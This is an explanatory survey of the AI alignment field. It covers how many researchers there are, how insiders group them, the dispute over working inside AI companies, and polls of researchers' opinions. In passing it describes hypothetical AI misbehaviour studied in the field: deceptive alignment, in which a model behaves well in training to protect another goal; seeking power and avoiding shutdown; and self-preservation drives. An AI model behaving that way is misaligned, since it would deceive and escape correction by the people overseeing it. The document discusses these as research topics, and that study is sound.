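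Christiano's few hundred include people who look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that humans cannot easily check, study how honesty learned in training carries over to new situations, do interpretability research, or provoke models into misbehaving to find their weaknesses. He thought it a stretch to say that such research isn't alignment just because it might not work at every level of capability. He suggested that somebody who wanted to work on alignment build "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the problem. Model organisms fall into the category that Nguyen and Barnett were unsure about.

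He also conceded that a few hundred is "fewer than you might think" and that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists undervalue foundational work. He saw a real chance that the incremental methods will break down if AI starts to improve very quickly, or that they will never work especially well, but he rejected the conclusion that they do not help.

Another commenter asked why Nguyen and Barnett counted the Alignment Research Center's speculative form of interpretability but nobody who builds on existing interpretability methods. The commenter argued that people who make commercial models more honest also learn how to oversee AI, even if their employers do not publish the results. To the commenter, it looked as though "having any current interaction with frontier models is seen as disqualifying". That is not quite fair, because Nguyen and Barnett said that some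 production alignment work, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, might help with superintelligence too. Still, they left all such work off the list. Their inclusion of debate is also hard to explain. One reader pointed out that debate does not scale indefinitely either, and that it only produces a training signal, which is not enough by itself to align anything.

A defender of the narrow count guessed at three reasons for it, but was unsure how far to believe them. Aligning human-level or superintelligent AI may be so different from aligning current models that success with one is little evidence about the other. People who want to align current models will also tend to choose methods that work only because the models are weak, since those methods are the easiest to find. Finally, perhaps writers should reserve the word "alignment" for more advanced systems. The defender added that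 people inside the AI companies probably have relevant private information, but also incentives that could bias them.

### The rival counts

As early as March 2023, a user called leopold complained in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, about how few people work on alignment. The user counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world and about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team.

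| Definition | Who qualifies | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work on aligning superintelligence (*PSA*, 2026) | The Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals | No figure; a very short list |
| Direct alignment work, including work on current models (Christiano, 2026) | Also people working on oversight, honesty, interpretability and similar problems | A few hundred |
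| Research on aligning human-level AI (*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, 2023) | Alignment researchers worldwide | About 300 |
| Technical AI safety research (2025 estimate) | Also people working on evaluations, control and other technical safety problems | About 600 full-time equivalents |
| All AI safety work (2025 estimate) | Also people in policy and other non-technical work | About 1,100 full-time equivalents |
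| Task reliability (Jha and colleagues, 2026) | Anyone who makes AI systems better at the tasks people give them | No count; certainly far more than the others |

These figures probably don't count the same group, so comparing leopold's 300 with Christiano's few hundred doesn't show that alignment research stood still for three years. The 2022 estimate for *all* technical AI safety researchers is also 300, and leopold was probably counting that larger group.

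### What is verbal and what is factual

Much of the argument over *PSA* is about definitions. Nguyen, Barnett and Christiano could agree on what every researcher in the field does and still count different numbers of alignment researchers. No experiment could settle whether "alignment" should apply only to work on superintelligence, or whether someone who builds a tool for other researchers is working on the problem directly. More precise terms would help, as the change of title already did. One commenter suggested "meta-alignment" for research that may prove useful but has no concrete plan for solving alignment, and put Google DeepMind's interpretability work and most of Anthropic's research in that category.

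Even the new title leaves questions open. One commenter asked whether Nguyen and Barnett meant methods that work at any level of capability, or methods that are good enough for the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. Developing the second kind could be much easier. The commenter also noticed that the post treats being aligned with human values and following human instructions as one aim. An AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips but will never act on it does not share human values, yet the commenter thought it would meet the standards of the Alignment Research Center, which wants models that reliably follow their specification.

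The factual question is whether work on today's models carries over to superintelligence. Commenters on *PSA* debated this mainly by analogy. One said that people have reached roughly human-level AI by trial and error, without any deep theory of intelligence, and that alignment will progress the same way. Others added that much of engineering had developed like this. Nicolas Appert invented canning about fifty years before germ theory explained why it works, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. Opponents cited general relativity and stealth aircraft, where theory came first or contributed most.

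The analogies are less conclusive than the participants hoped. One participant observed that early engineers could make mistakes without killing everyone; an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. Another pointed out that the great benefit of theory is that it lets people get something right the first time. Without germ theory, an inventor might not think of boiling the can. Trial and error has a good record where people survived the errors, but those who favour the narrow count doubt that people would survive errors with superintelligence. One commenter accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record but still preferred it, because an experiment on a real superintelligence would mean building "the thing that kills us".

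Experimenting on weaker systems is the obvious answer, but it works only if the lessons carry over to stronger ones. A commenter in the thread called it the only realistic way forward because people can delay superintelligence for only so long, but that time limit doesn't affect whether the lessons carry over.

Researchers could test part of this now. One proposal on LessWrong is to ask whether people who had only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have found methods to prevent serious misbehaviour in a much more capable later model. If years of work on the old model produced nothing that helped with the new one, Christiano's position would look much weaker. Success would strengthen it less, because people can still catch and correct the later model's mistakes but may not be able to do so with a superintelligence.

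Nobody in the discussion of *PSA* cited a test of this kind. Christiano relied on years of thinking about the problem, and the person who argued for the narrow count only half believed it. Yet the narrow count is most useful to someone who already accepts that work on current models will not carry over to superintelligence. If it does carry over, a donor who funds more interpretability or oversight research adds to the few hundred people whose work is already relevant to superintelligence, but if it doesn't, the same donation adds nobody to Nguyen and Barnett's short list.

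## How researchers divide themselves into groups

Several insiders have skipped the argument over definitions and simply sorted their colleagues by how they think, where they work or what they study.

### Ngo's five clusters

In his short post *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, Richard Ngo sorted people by how they think about AI risk. The post probably dates from 2022 or 2023, when Ngo worked at OpenAI. He named Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who only took up AI safety in mid-2022, as a central figure, and he described MIRI's people by their research, which fits the period before the institute turned to policy and public warning.

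Members of the MIRI cluster think AI will very probably cause an existential catastrophe. They base this view on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown, and on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect some other goal. Their work is very different from mainstream machine learning. Ngo named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as central members.

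People in the structural risk cluster also think doom is more likely than not, but for different reasons. They worry about risks from whole systems rather than from a single AI, interactions among multiple AIs, and forces outside the training process, such as market competition, that could favour dangerous AIs. Much of their work is close to ordinary machine learning research, but more speculative than is usual in that field. Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger and Andrew Critch are the cluster's central figures.

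Ngo named the Constellation cluster after a shared office and placed Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Holden Karnofsky in it. Its members are more optimistic than those in the first two clusters, and they worry more than the structural group about an AI that seeks power for itself. Their research is more conceptual than most machine learning research.

Members of the prosaic cluster experiment on real models and take seriously the scaling hypothesis, roughly the idea that making models bigger will keep making them more capable. They tend to distrust theoretical arguments and to expect human-level AI soon. The central members are Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever.

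The mainstream cluster is the closest to ordinary machine learning. Its members prefer research that should be valuable whatever happens, and don't usually start from a particular disaster and work backwards to the research that would prevent it. They worry about both misuse and misalignment of AI, but typically more about misuse. Ngo named Aaronson and David Bau as examples.

Ngo warned that any such division is "very lossy" and asked readers not to overemphasise the differences when the groups agree on so much. He treated the clusters as roughly equal in size, but this was a gut feeling and depended on who was counted.

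The clusters' names come from an organisation, a theory of the danger, an office, a research method and a neighbouring discipline, so one person can easily fit two of them. Christiano invented the term "prosaic alignment", but Ngo put him in the Constellation cluster rather than the prosaic one. The clusters can be ordered fairly well by their distance from mainstream machine learning, and those closer to it are mostly less pessimistic. The exception is the structural risk cluster, whose members expect doom even though many of them do research that an ordinary machine learning department would recognise.

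### Maps drawn on other principles

Other insiders divide researchers into only two groups. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson jokes that if alignment is a religion, it is now big enough to have branches. He calls Yudkowsky and MIRI's branch "Orthodox" and his own "Reform". He thought the Reform branch already included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

*aog's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's running notes, contains a similar map of two groups that differ in tactics as well as beliefs. The first consists of MIRI, LessWrong, the company Conjecture and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. Its members have a high P(doom) and want to pause or stop AI development. The second consists of Constellation, Redwood Research, Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI companies' models. Members of the second group work on prosaic techniques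 and try to make the best of the current course by working with the companies.

*A simple alignment typology*, another LessWrong post, sorts people into five groups, from most to least optimistic: sceptics, humanists, empiricists, rationalists and fatalists. Empiricists and rationalists agree that the problem is hard and that human-level AI will arrive soon. Empiricists would accept some risk and make AI more capable in order to learn from it, while rationalists want to understand as much as possible first. Sceptics don't expect human-level AI in any relevant time frame, so the typology classifies opinions about alignment, and many of the people it includes would not call themselves alignment researchers.

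In August 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which is mostly arranged by organisation. This arrangement is the most practical for a newcomer looking for a job, but it is less good for tracing ideas, which move between organisations. The post credited shard theory, a small research programme on how training shapes a model's values, with the insight that reward reinforces a system's behaviour but is not what the system aims at. One commenter complained that "savvy people" had known this for at least five years, while another did not think the question was settled.

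Maps organised by research agenda avoid some of this, because several organisations can share an entry. The most ambitious is a yearly review by the research group Arb. The newest edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), organises about 800 links under headings such as interpretability, control, evaluations, theory and getting AI to solve the problem. The compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. It excludes policy and misuse.

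The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also counts how many agendas address each problem on a 2023 list by David Dalrymple (davidad). It finds 24 that deal with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that deal with the tendency of a goal-seeking AI to resist correction, the subject of MIRI's 2014 paper on corrigibility. The gap is suggestive, but an agenda may be one person's project or involve hundreds of people. The compilers guessed that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on nudging existing models into better behaviour, mostly in the companies' own training teams. That would be nearly everyone in the 2025 estimate of *all* technical safety researchers, so the two counts must use different definitions.

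Amodei's place on a map of the field depends heavily on how the map groups researchers. Ngo puts him with Leike and Sutskever, as someone who trusts experiments and expects powerful AI soon. Aog's map puts Amodei's company in the same group as Constellation, which Ngo treats as a separate cluster. The *Shallow Review* lists him under pragmatic interpretability, which applies interpretability tools to immediate safety problems, alongside the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda and the philosopher David Chalmers. He is probably listed there because he runs a company and has publicly urged more interpretability research. None of these placements is wrong, but a reader who saw only the last would not learn that Amodei decides how fast one of the leading AI companies moves.

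Classifications like these depend heavily on who makes them. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI admits in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) that their taxonomy is probably biased towards the areas they know best. A reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations in the *Shallow Review*, found that three works listed under AE Studio's approach had correct links but titles that did not exist, and suspected that a language model had made up the titles.

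One insider's classification of researchers is good evidence that someone who knows the field well finds a distinction useful, but poor evidence of how many people belong to each group. A list of central members also doesn't show how to classify the others. Agreement among several people who classified researchers independently would be stronger evidence. Ngo, Aaronson and aog all put MIRI at one extreme, which probably reflects a real feature of the field, though they move in overlapping circles and may have learned the contrast from one another. They agree much less about how to divide everyone else.

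### The clusters in late 2026

Several of the people Ngo named have changed jobs. Leike left OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, so one company has employed central members of both the prosaic and Constellation clusters. Sutskever left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence. Christiano joined the American government's AI safety institute, and Krueger was a founding research director of the British one. Ngo's map has no category for such institutes, which barely existed when he drew it.

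Ngo described MIRI's cluster by its view of the danger and its style of research. Since MIRI turned to policy and public warning, the two no longer describe the same group. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold the view, while MIRI's former agent foundations researchers continue their work elsewhere.

The clusters may also have grown further apart socially. Raymond Douglas (2026) writes in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that, as he understands it, Constellation at some point withdrew MIRI's access to its offices because MIRI was too confrontational towards the AI companies.

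Campaigners for a pause are the most obvious omission. Ngo had no reason to include them, since they do not do alignment research, but writers often count them as part of the community. In a later comment about which critics an event should invite, Ngo listed a "Pause AI cluster" separately from the MIRI cluster. He named Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of PauseAI, as the likely representative of the first, and suggested Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka for the second. On aog's map, the campaigners and MIRI are in one group.

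Some newer organisations fit two of the old clusters. Resolution, which Nguyen and Barnett listed under its former name, Sequent, offered Ngo a job in agent foundations, the speciality of the MIRI cluster. But it also plans to automate alignment research, which depends on the powerful models that people in the prosaic cluster build. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worries that this plan will mostly speed AI up, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher. He is hardly neutral, since Resolution withdrew its offer because of his public political opinions and he now advises people not to work there. But he had written up this worry and shown it to Resolution while it was still interviewing him.

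By February 2026 Ngo was using a much rougher division himself. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) splits the safety community into a part tied to effective altruism and a part tied to LessWrong. The first part includes Open Philanthropy, most company safety teams and the organisations based at Constellation, and has most of the money and jobs. Ngo thinks nearly all the important new ideas come from people who keep their distance from that part. His examples include a loose group of writers who try to understand language models through the personas the models adopt. One commenter, leogao, was unconvinced that this work had "produced anything of value".

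### How hard the problem is

The clusters differed partly in P(doom), and people in the field still disagree widely about how hard alignment will be. Chris Olah once drew the possibilities as a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, in between. More money and staff should help a great deal if alignment is like Apollo. If it is like P versus NP, nobody knows what idea is missing, researchers may not find it in time even with a bigger budget, and the case for a halt is much stronger.

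Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job, as mentioned earlier, is near the easy end. In interviews Transformer published in early 2026, he gave two main reasons. The first is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so understand human values "fairly innately", which researchers in the 2010s did not expect. The second is that people can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize control. He expects no model to get that far ahead because new models cost a great deal, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend. Leike likewise thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

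Yudkowsky still fears there will not be enough time for this before human-level AI arrives. Amodei is somewhere between them. He agrees that models pick up humanlike motives from their training text, but he thinks trouble is especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have far more ways to deceive them. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

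Researchers disagree partly about whether people will make the effort to build safe AI. Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. He estimates that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If they are right, two people can agree about the technical problem and still give very different odds of survival because one trusts governments more.

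### Whether evidence from current models carries over

The optimists base their case on existing models. Leike, who makes part of that case, also told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, agrees that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that point, even though the basic methods for supervising AI with AI have worked better than he expected.

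All three still think present-day experiments are useful. Hubinger values model organisms, the deliberately misaligned models that came up in the dispute over *PSA*, because researchers can test whether a method works on them.

Leike's remark also became outdated quickly. By November 2026 AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A model that is better than people at mathematics isn't necessarily better at deceiving them, but researchers can now at least study oversight in a subject where the model is more capable than its overseers. Mathematics is an unusually easy case because a computer can check a proof that no person has understood, and nobody has an equivalent check for a model's advice about politics or its intentions.

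Ngo has complained that much of the field does not try to produce something that could solve alignment. One reply was that monitoring, control and better oversight could each prevent a catastrophe, although it might be impossible to know this in advance. Some researchers will accept methods that probably work, while others want to know that a method works before anyone relies on it. No amount of good behaviour from today's models will convince the second group.

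### Two ways of describing AI

Ngo traces some of these disputes to a difference in "ontology", the set of concepts a group uses to describe its subject. In the 2010s, most machine learning researchers thought of an AI as an agent with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, so giving the agent a goal meant writing the formula. Alignment researchers instead talked about corrigibility, whether the goal an AI acquires matches the one it was trained on, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is an AI being trained or tested).

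The two groups had trouble discussing even simple ideas. An alignment researcher might imagine telling an AI in plain English what to do. A machine learning researcher of the time would have seen this as a kind of category mistake, because goals came from reward functions, not sentences. Language models then turned out to follow instructions, and researchers now test them for situational awareness. Ngo regards this as a victory for the alignment concepts. But he thinks machine learning researchers have added them to their vocabulary without working out how they fit, so most would give a confused answer if asked *why* a model follows instructions.

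Ngo also regrets trying to translate older alignment ideas into terms that machine learning researchers would accept. That was the main aim of his paper on alignment and deep learning, which he now values much less. He thinks such translation can do harm. The term "goal misgeneralisation", for instance, suggests that there was a correct way for an AI to extend what it learned in training and that it picked a wrong one. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct" has no clear meaning there. He blames Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, for pushing the field to engage with machine learning on machine learning's terms. He is less sure about Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", where machine learning vocabulary seems to have helped people do interesting experiments, and he grants that mainstream researchers made the alignment side more precise.

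Ngo's history probably gives machine learning researchers too little credit. The models that made "giving an AI an instruction" a sensible phrase came out of machine learning, with the help of the human-feedback methods that Christiano and others developed there. If everyone in alignment had ignored that field, their concepts might have been just as good, but they would have had less influence on how today's models work. It is also hard to know which objections were fair and which were nitpicking, and Ngo relies mostly on his memory to distinguish them.

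The contrast does help to explain the five clusters, which Ngo had described largely by their distance from mainstream machine learning. He now applies the same criticism to the alignment community. He thinks "scheming", "P(doom)", "timelines" and the distinction between misuse and misalignment have become as stale as reward functions once were, and that people who build their thinking on them cannot think clearly about human-level AI. If he is right, most of the maps have a problem too, because they sort people by their answers to questions in these terms.

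### Whether to work inside the AI companies

This became the most public disagreement in the autumn of 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), the new development was that key people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

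Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped, because less careful people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in an enormous harm if they continue. Benton's former manager, Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and stayed. Benton left mainly because a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, and an independent assessor can do something about that.

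On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that America must build the technology before China does, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are now doing the same.

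He concedes that people have real reasons to stay, mainly that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He could also benefit from the appeal, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI by other means and wants to hire such people. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, so those who leave have at least one well-funded place to work.

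The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists read, argues against this kind of exit in his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which means quitting and then explaining one's fears to the press and governments. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which the more responsible companies would go as fast as they can, reach very powerful AI well ahead of everyone else, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up.

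Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C, despite its gentler tone, amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic plan to win the AI race. Both assume that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should speed up. Buterin admires Alexander and claims only medium confidence. He passes quickly over one difference, which is that plan C is worthwhile only if the leading company stops to work on safety once it is ahead. If Bengio is right that the companies have already given safety research a lower priority, his reply is therefore more damaging than Buterin's.

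Douglas argues from incentives instead. He distinguishes an "inside game" of winning influence with the companies from an "outside game" of putting public pressure on them, and thinks a healthy movement would play both. But each person chooses which game to play, and most of the rewards are on the inside. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, once used one of its biggest grants to get a seat on OpenAI's board, and it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Young researchers want mentors at the leading companies, and Douglas has heard of some who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job there. The number of people who stay on the inside is therefore weak evidence that staying is the better plan, though this doesn't show that any one of them is wrong to stay.

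### Whether to stop

MIRI and the pause campaigns want a halt. Benton asks for less. He thinks that holding AI progress at today's pace "could be a win", because the companies are aiming for something much faster. He is optimistic that people can build the technical tools for this. He sees the obstacles as weak political will and the risk that companies could be penalized under antitrust law for agreeing to slow down together.

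The heads of the companies now use similar language. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", which means coordinating to slow AI progress. Bengio reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave speeches very like his own to the UN Security Council, but he does not believe they act on what they said.

By late 2026, hardly any prominent people in this argument defended developing AI at full speed as good in itself. They disagreed about whether to stop or only slow down, and whether anyone should do so before the others agree. A person can support a coordinated slowdown and still work at a company that is going as fast as it can, which is roughly Amodei's position. Someone who wants an immediate stop would see this as opposition.

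### Do the positions go together?

On aog's map, people with a high P(doom) want to stop AI, and the others work with the companies. This makes some sense, because someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everyone has little reason to support a plan that depends on learning from failures.

However, people's views match these groups only loosely. One reader of Aaronson's list of differences between Orthodox and Reform agreed with six statements from one side and two from the other. The same reader later decided that opinions do cluster to some extent. For example, people who think that existing kinds of neural network will lead to human-level AI are keener on alignment research that uses existing models.

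Well-known individuals don't fit neatly into groups either. Hubinger and Benton worked on the same team and both consider the danger grave, but one stayed at Anthropic and the other left. Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because the problem looked manageable to him. Bengio wants people to quit because it does not look manageable to him, and he wants AI to slow down even as he raises money to build an AI system. Stephen Casper is optimistic about alignment methods but wants governments to prepare for disaster. People also fear different outcomes. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, interviewees most often described a takeover by misaligned AI, but some worried more about instability and extreme inequality.

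Whether to work at an AI company depends on more than P(doom). It also depends on whether a less careful person would take the job, whether managers listen to safety staff, and whether a warning from outside would carry more weight. Two equally worried people can reasonably disagree on these questions. Nearly all the examples here are people who chose to explain themselves publicly, so they show that such combinations of beliefs and career choices exist, but they are poor evidence of how common those combinations are among less public researchers.

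## What surveys of alignment researchers show

Surveys can reach researchers who have never stated their views in public, so they could show how common each opinion is. Ideally, a surveyor would sample at random from a complete list of alignment researchers, but nobody has one, partly because people disagree about who belongs on it. Most surveyors therefore post an invitation and take whoever answers, which can skew the results. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of one 2021 survey estimated that half its responses had come from the audience of a single YouTuber.

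### The AE Studio survey of 2024

In the spring of 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research, posted an online survey on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. About 125 people answered. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that most were under 30, 84% were men, and roughly 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. About 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The employers they named included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, but not MIRI or Google DeepMind, though naming an employer was optional.

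A sample of 125 people is large for a field with only a few hundred technical researchers. The survey's main weakness is therefore the chance that the people who answered differ from those who didn't, rather than its size.

The form began with questions about careers and personality. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about alignment, and later said how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed with each statement.

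The surveyed researchers broadly agreed on several points. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, but they tended to reject the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, then prosaic methods, then getting AI to solve alignment, and least excited about theory. They differed more in their moral outlook. Most put little weight on tradition and a lot on compassion, but their scores for valuing liberty formed a rough bell curve.

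The surveyed alignment researchers predicted one another's ranking of research directions very accurately, but they predicted answers to other questions poorly. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, yet they thought the community did. They also thought the community saw alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, and they overestimated how much it valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5.

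Berg and colleagues treat these as cases of a community misjudging itself. That may be right, but respondents had to decide whom "the alignment research community" meant. Someone who pictured the field's best-known figures could have predicted their opinions correctly and still missed the average answer of the 125 mostly young people who responded to a post on LessWrong. The survey form provides no way to tell whether respondents misjudged the people surveyed or correctly judged a different group.

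One respondent raised a more specific worry about the sample. They had seen the survey in the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme short of money, and had filled it in largely to earn the camp $40, though they weren't sure they had done enough to be called an alignment researcher. AE Studio made 37 of its 93 donations to the camp, more than to any other organisation, which fits this account. AE Studio replied that the camp had been appealing publicly for funds, that only 7 of 124 respondents reported being involved with it, and that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work.

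The same respondent then checked whether experience made a difference. About 55% of people who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. The overall figure of two-thirds therefore depends on how many newcomers answered, but it would be at least about 55% with any mix of the two groups. This makes it more certain that a majority supports a pause than that the majority is two-thirds. Even the majority is not certain, because people who favour a pause may be more likely to fill in surveys about alignment, whether or not they have published.

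A companion survey gives another reason for caution. AE Studio also recruited effective altruists by posting an invitation online, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that they rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A commenter who had run much larger surveys of the movement disputed this. In those surveys, AI risk came only slightly behind global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare, and the most engaged members favored long-term causes much more than the overall average suggested. There is no larger survey of alignment researchers to check the smaller one against.

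Results for small subgroups are even less reliable. Berg and colleagues think women in the field hold meaningfully different views on basic questions about alignment, but the sample of 125 was 84% male, so it included at most about 20 women.

### Safety researchers and other AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts in general. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that Field had also joined. About 10% (111 people) replied. Of these, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked on AI safety.

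The 9% is a very small group. The percentages fit a total of 86 answers to the question about jobs, which would make it eight people. The average scores for safety researchers are all exact sevenths, so they probably come from seven. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and some of the averages were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
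|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce human-level AI or better | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

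On the first two statements, the gap between safety researchers and academics is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in samples this small), so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with seven people. A bigger concern is that most of the seven came from a single fellowship, whose members may have read the same things and talked to one another. On the last two statements, the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

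Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument behind much of the MIRI cluster's pessimism. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Empirical risk minimisation is a standard theoretical idea in machine learning, the academics and engineers' own field, but 43% of all respondents had little or no familiarity with it.

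Field found that certain answers to the statements tended to go together, and describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

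The two worldviews overlap. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The same correlations would appear if people were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most in the middle.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also had each respondent read one of four texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem and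 a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This counts slightly against Field's explanation, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

Opinion among other AI researchers may also have changed since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If so, wanting to slow AI down would no longer reliably distinguish alignment researchers from the rest.

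### The CaML polls of 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, including animals. It started polling in June 2026. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked forum readers to vote on several disputed statements. In the second round, at the end of July, CaML also put 14 of the 15 statements to a panel of researchers, who answered in private. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes across the 15 polls, an average of about 96 per poll, and many people presumably voted in several. CaML does not appear to have published a later round.

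Both groups answered on a scale from -5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). They differed most on whether additional work on s-risk (the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than additional work on existential risk. The panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters averaged -1.2.

The panel's membership probably explains much of this. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* names all 14:

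- The blogger Scott Alexander, Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research and David Manheim of ALTER
- Oscar Horta of Animal Ethics, Max Taylor of ACE, which evaluates animal charities, and Jeff Sebo of New York University
- Tobias Baumann of CRS, which works on reducing suffering, Tristan Katz of Rethink Priorities and Dawn Drescher of Impartial Priorities
- Chris Pang of NVIDIA, Javier Ferrando of Amazon and Raphael Sarfati of the interpretability company Goodfire
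- Michael Dickens and Cameron Holmes, who are independent

Howie Lempel, a reader, counted about five of the 14 researchers on CaML's panel who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one who worked on astronomical suffering (s-risk), and at least one more with similar interests. He doubted that anyone would put close to half of core alignment researchers in those categories. CaML agreed that the panel was more focused on s-risk than the field, but thought it useful to have people who had thought deeply about the subject. It kept a caveat about this near the end of the report and changed its description of the panel to say that most members are "s-risk focused". In the version it posted on LessWrong, CaML described them only as 14 researchers.

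The panel was also badly split on the question, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.2. With only 14 people, the average has a standard error of about 0.86, so a similar panel could easily have come out neutral. The 2.4-point gap between the panel and the voters is harder to attribute to chance. No forum poll had a standard deviation above 3.1, so with the usual number of voters the gap would be roughly two and a half times its standard error. The two groups probably do disagree, but CaML chose the panel largely from people who work on suffering, so the gap doesn't show that alignment experts care more about s-risk than ordinary members of the community do.

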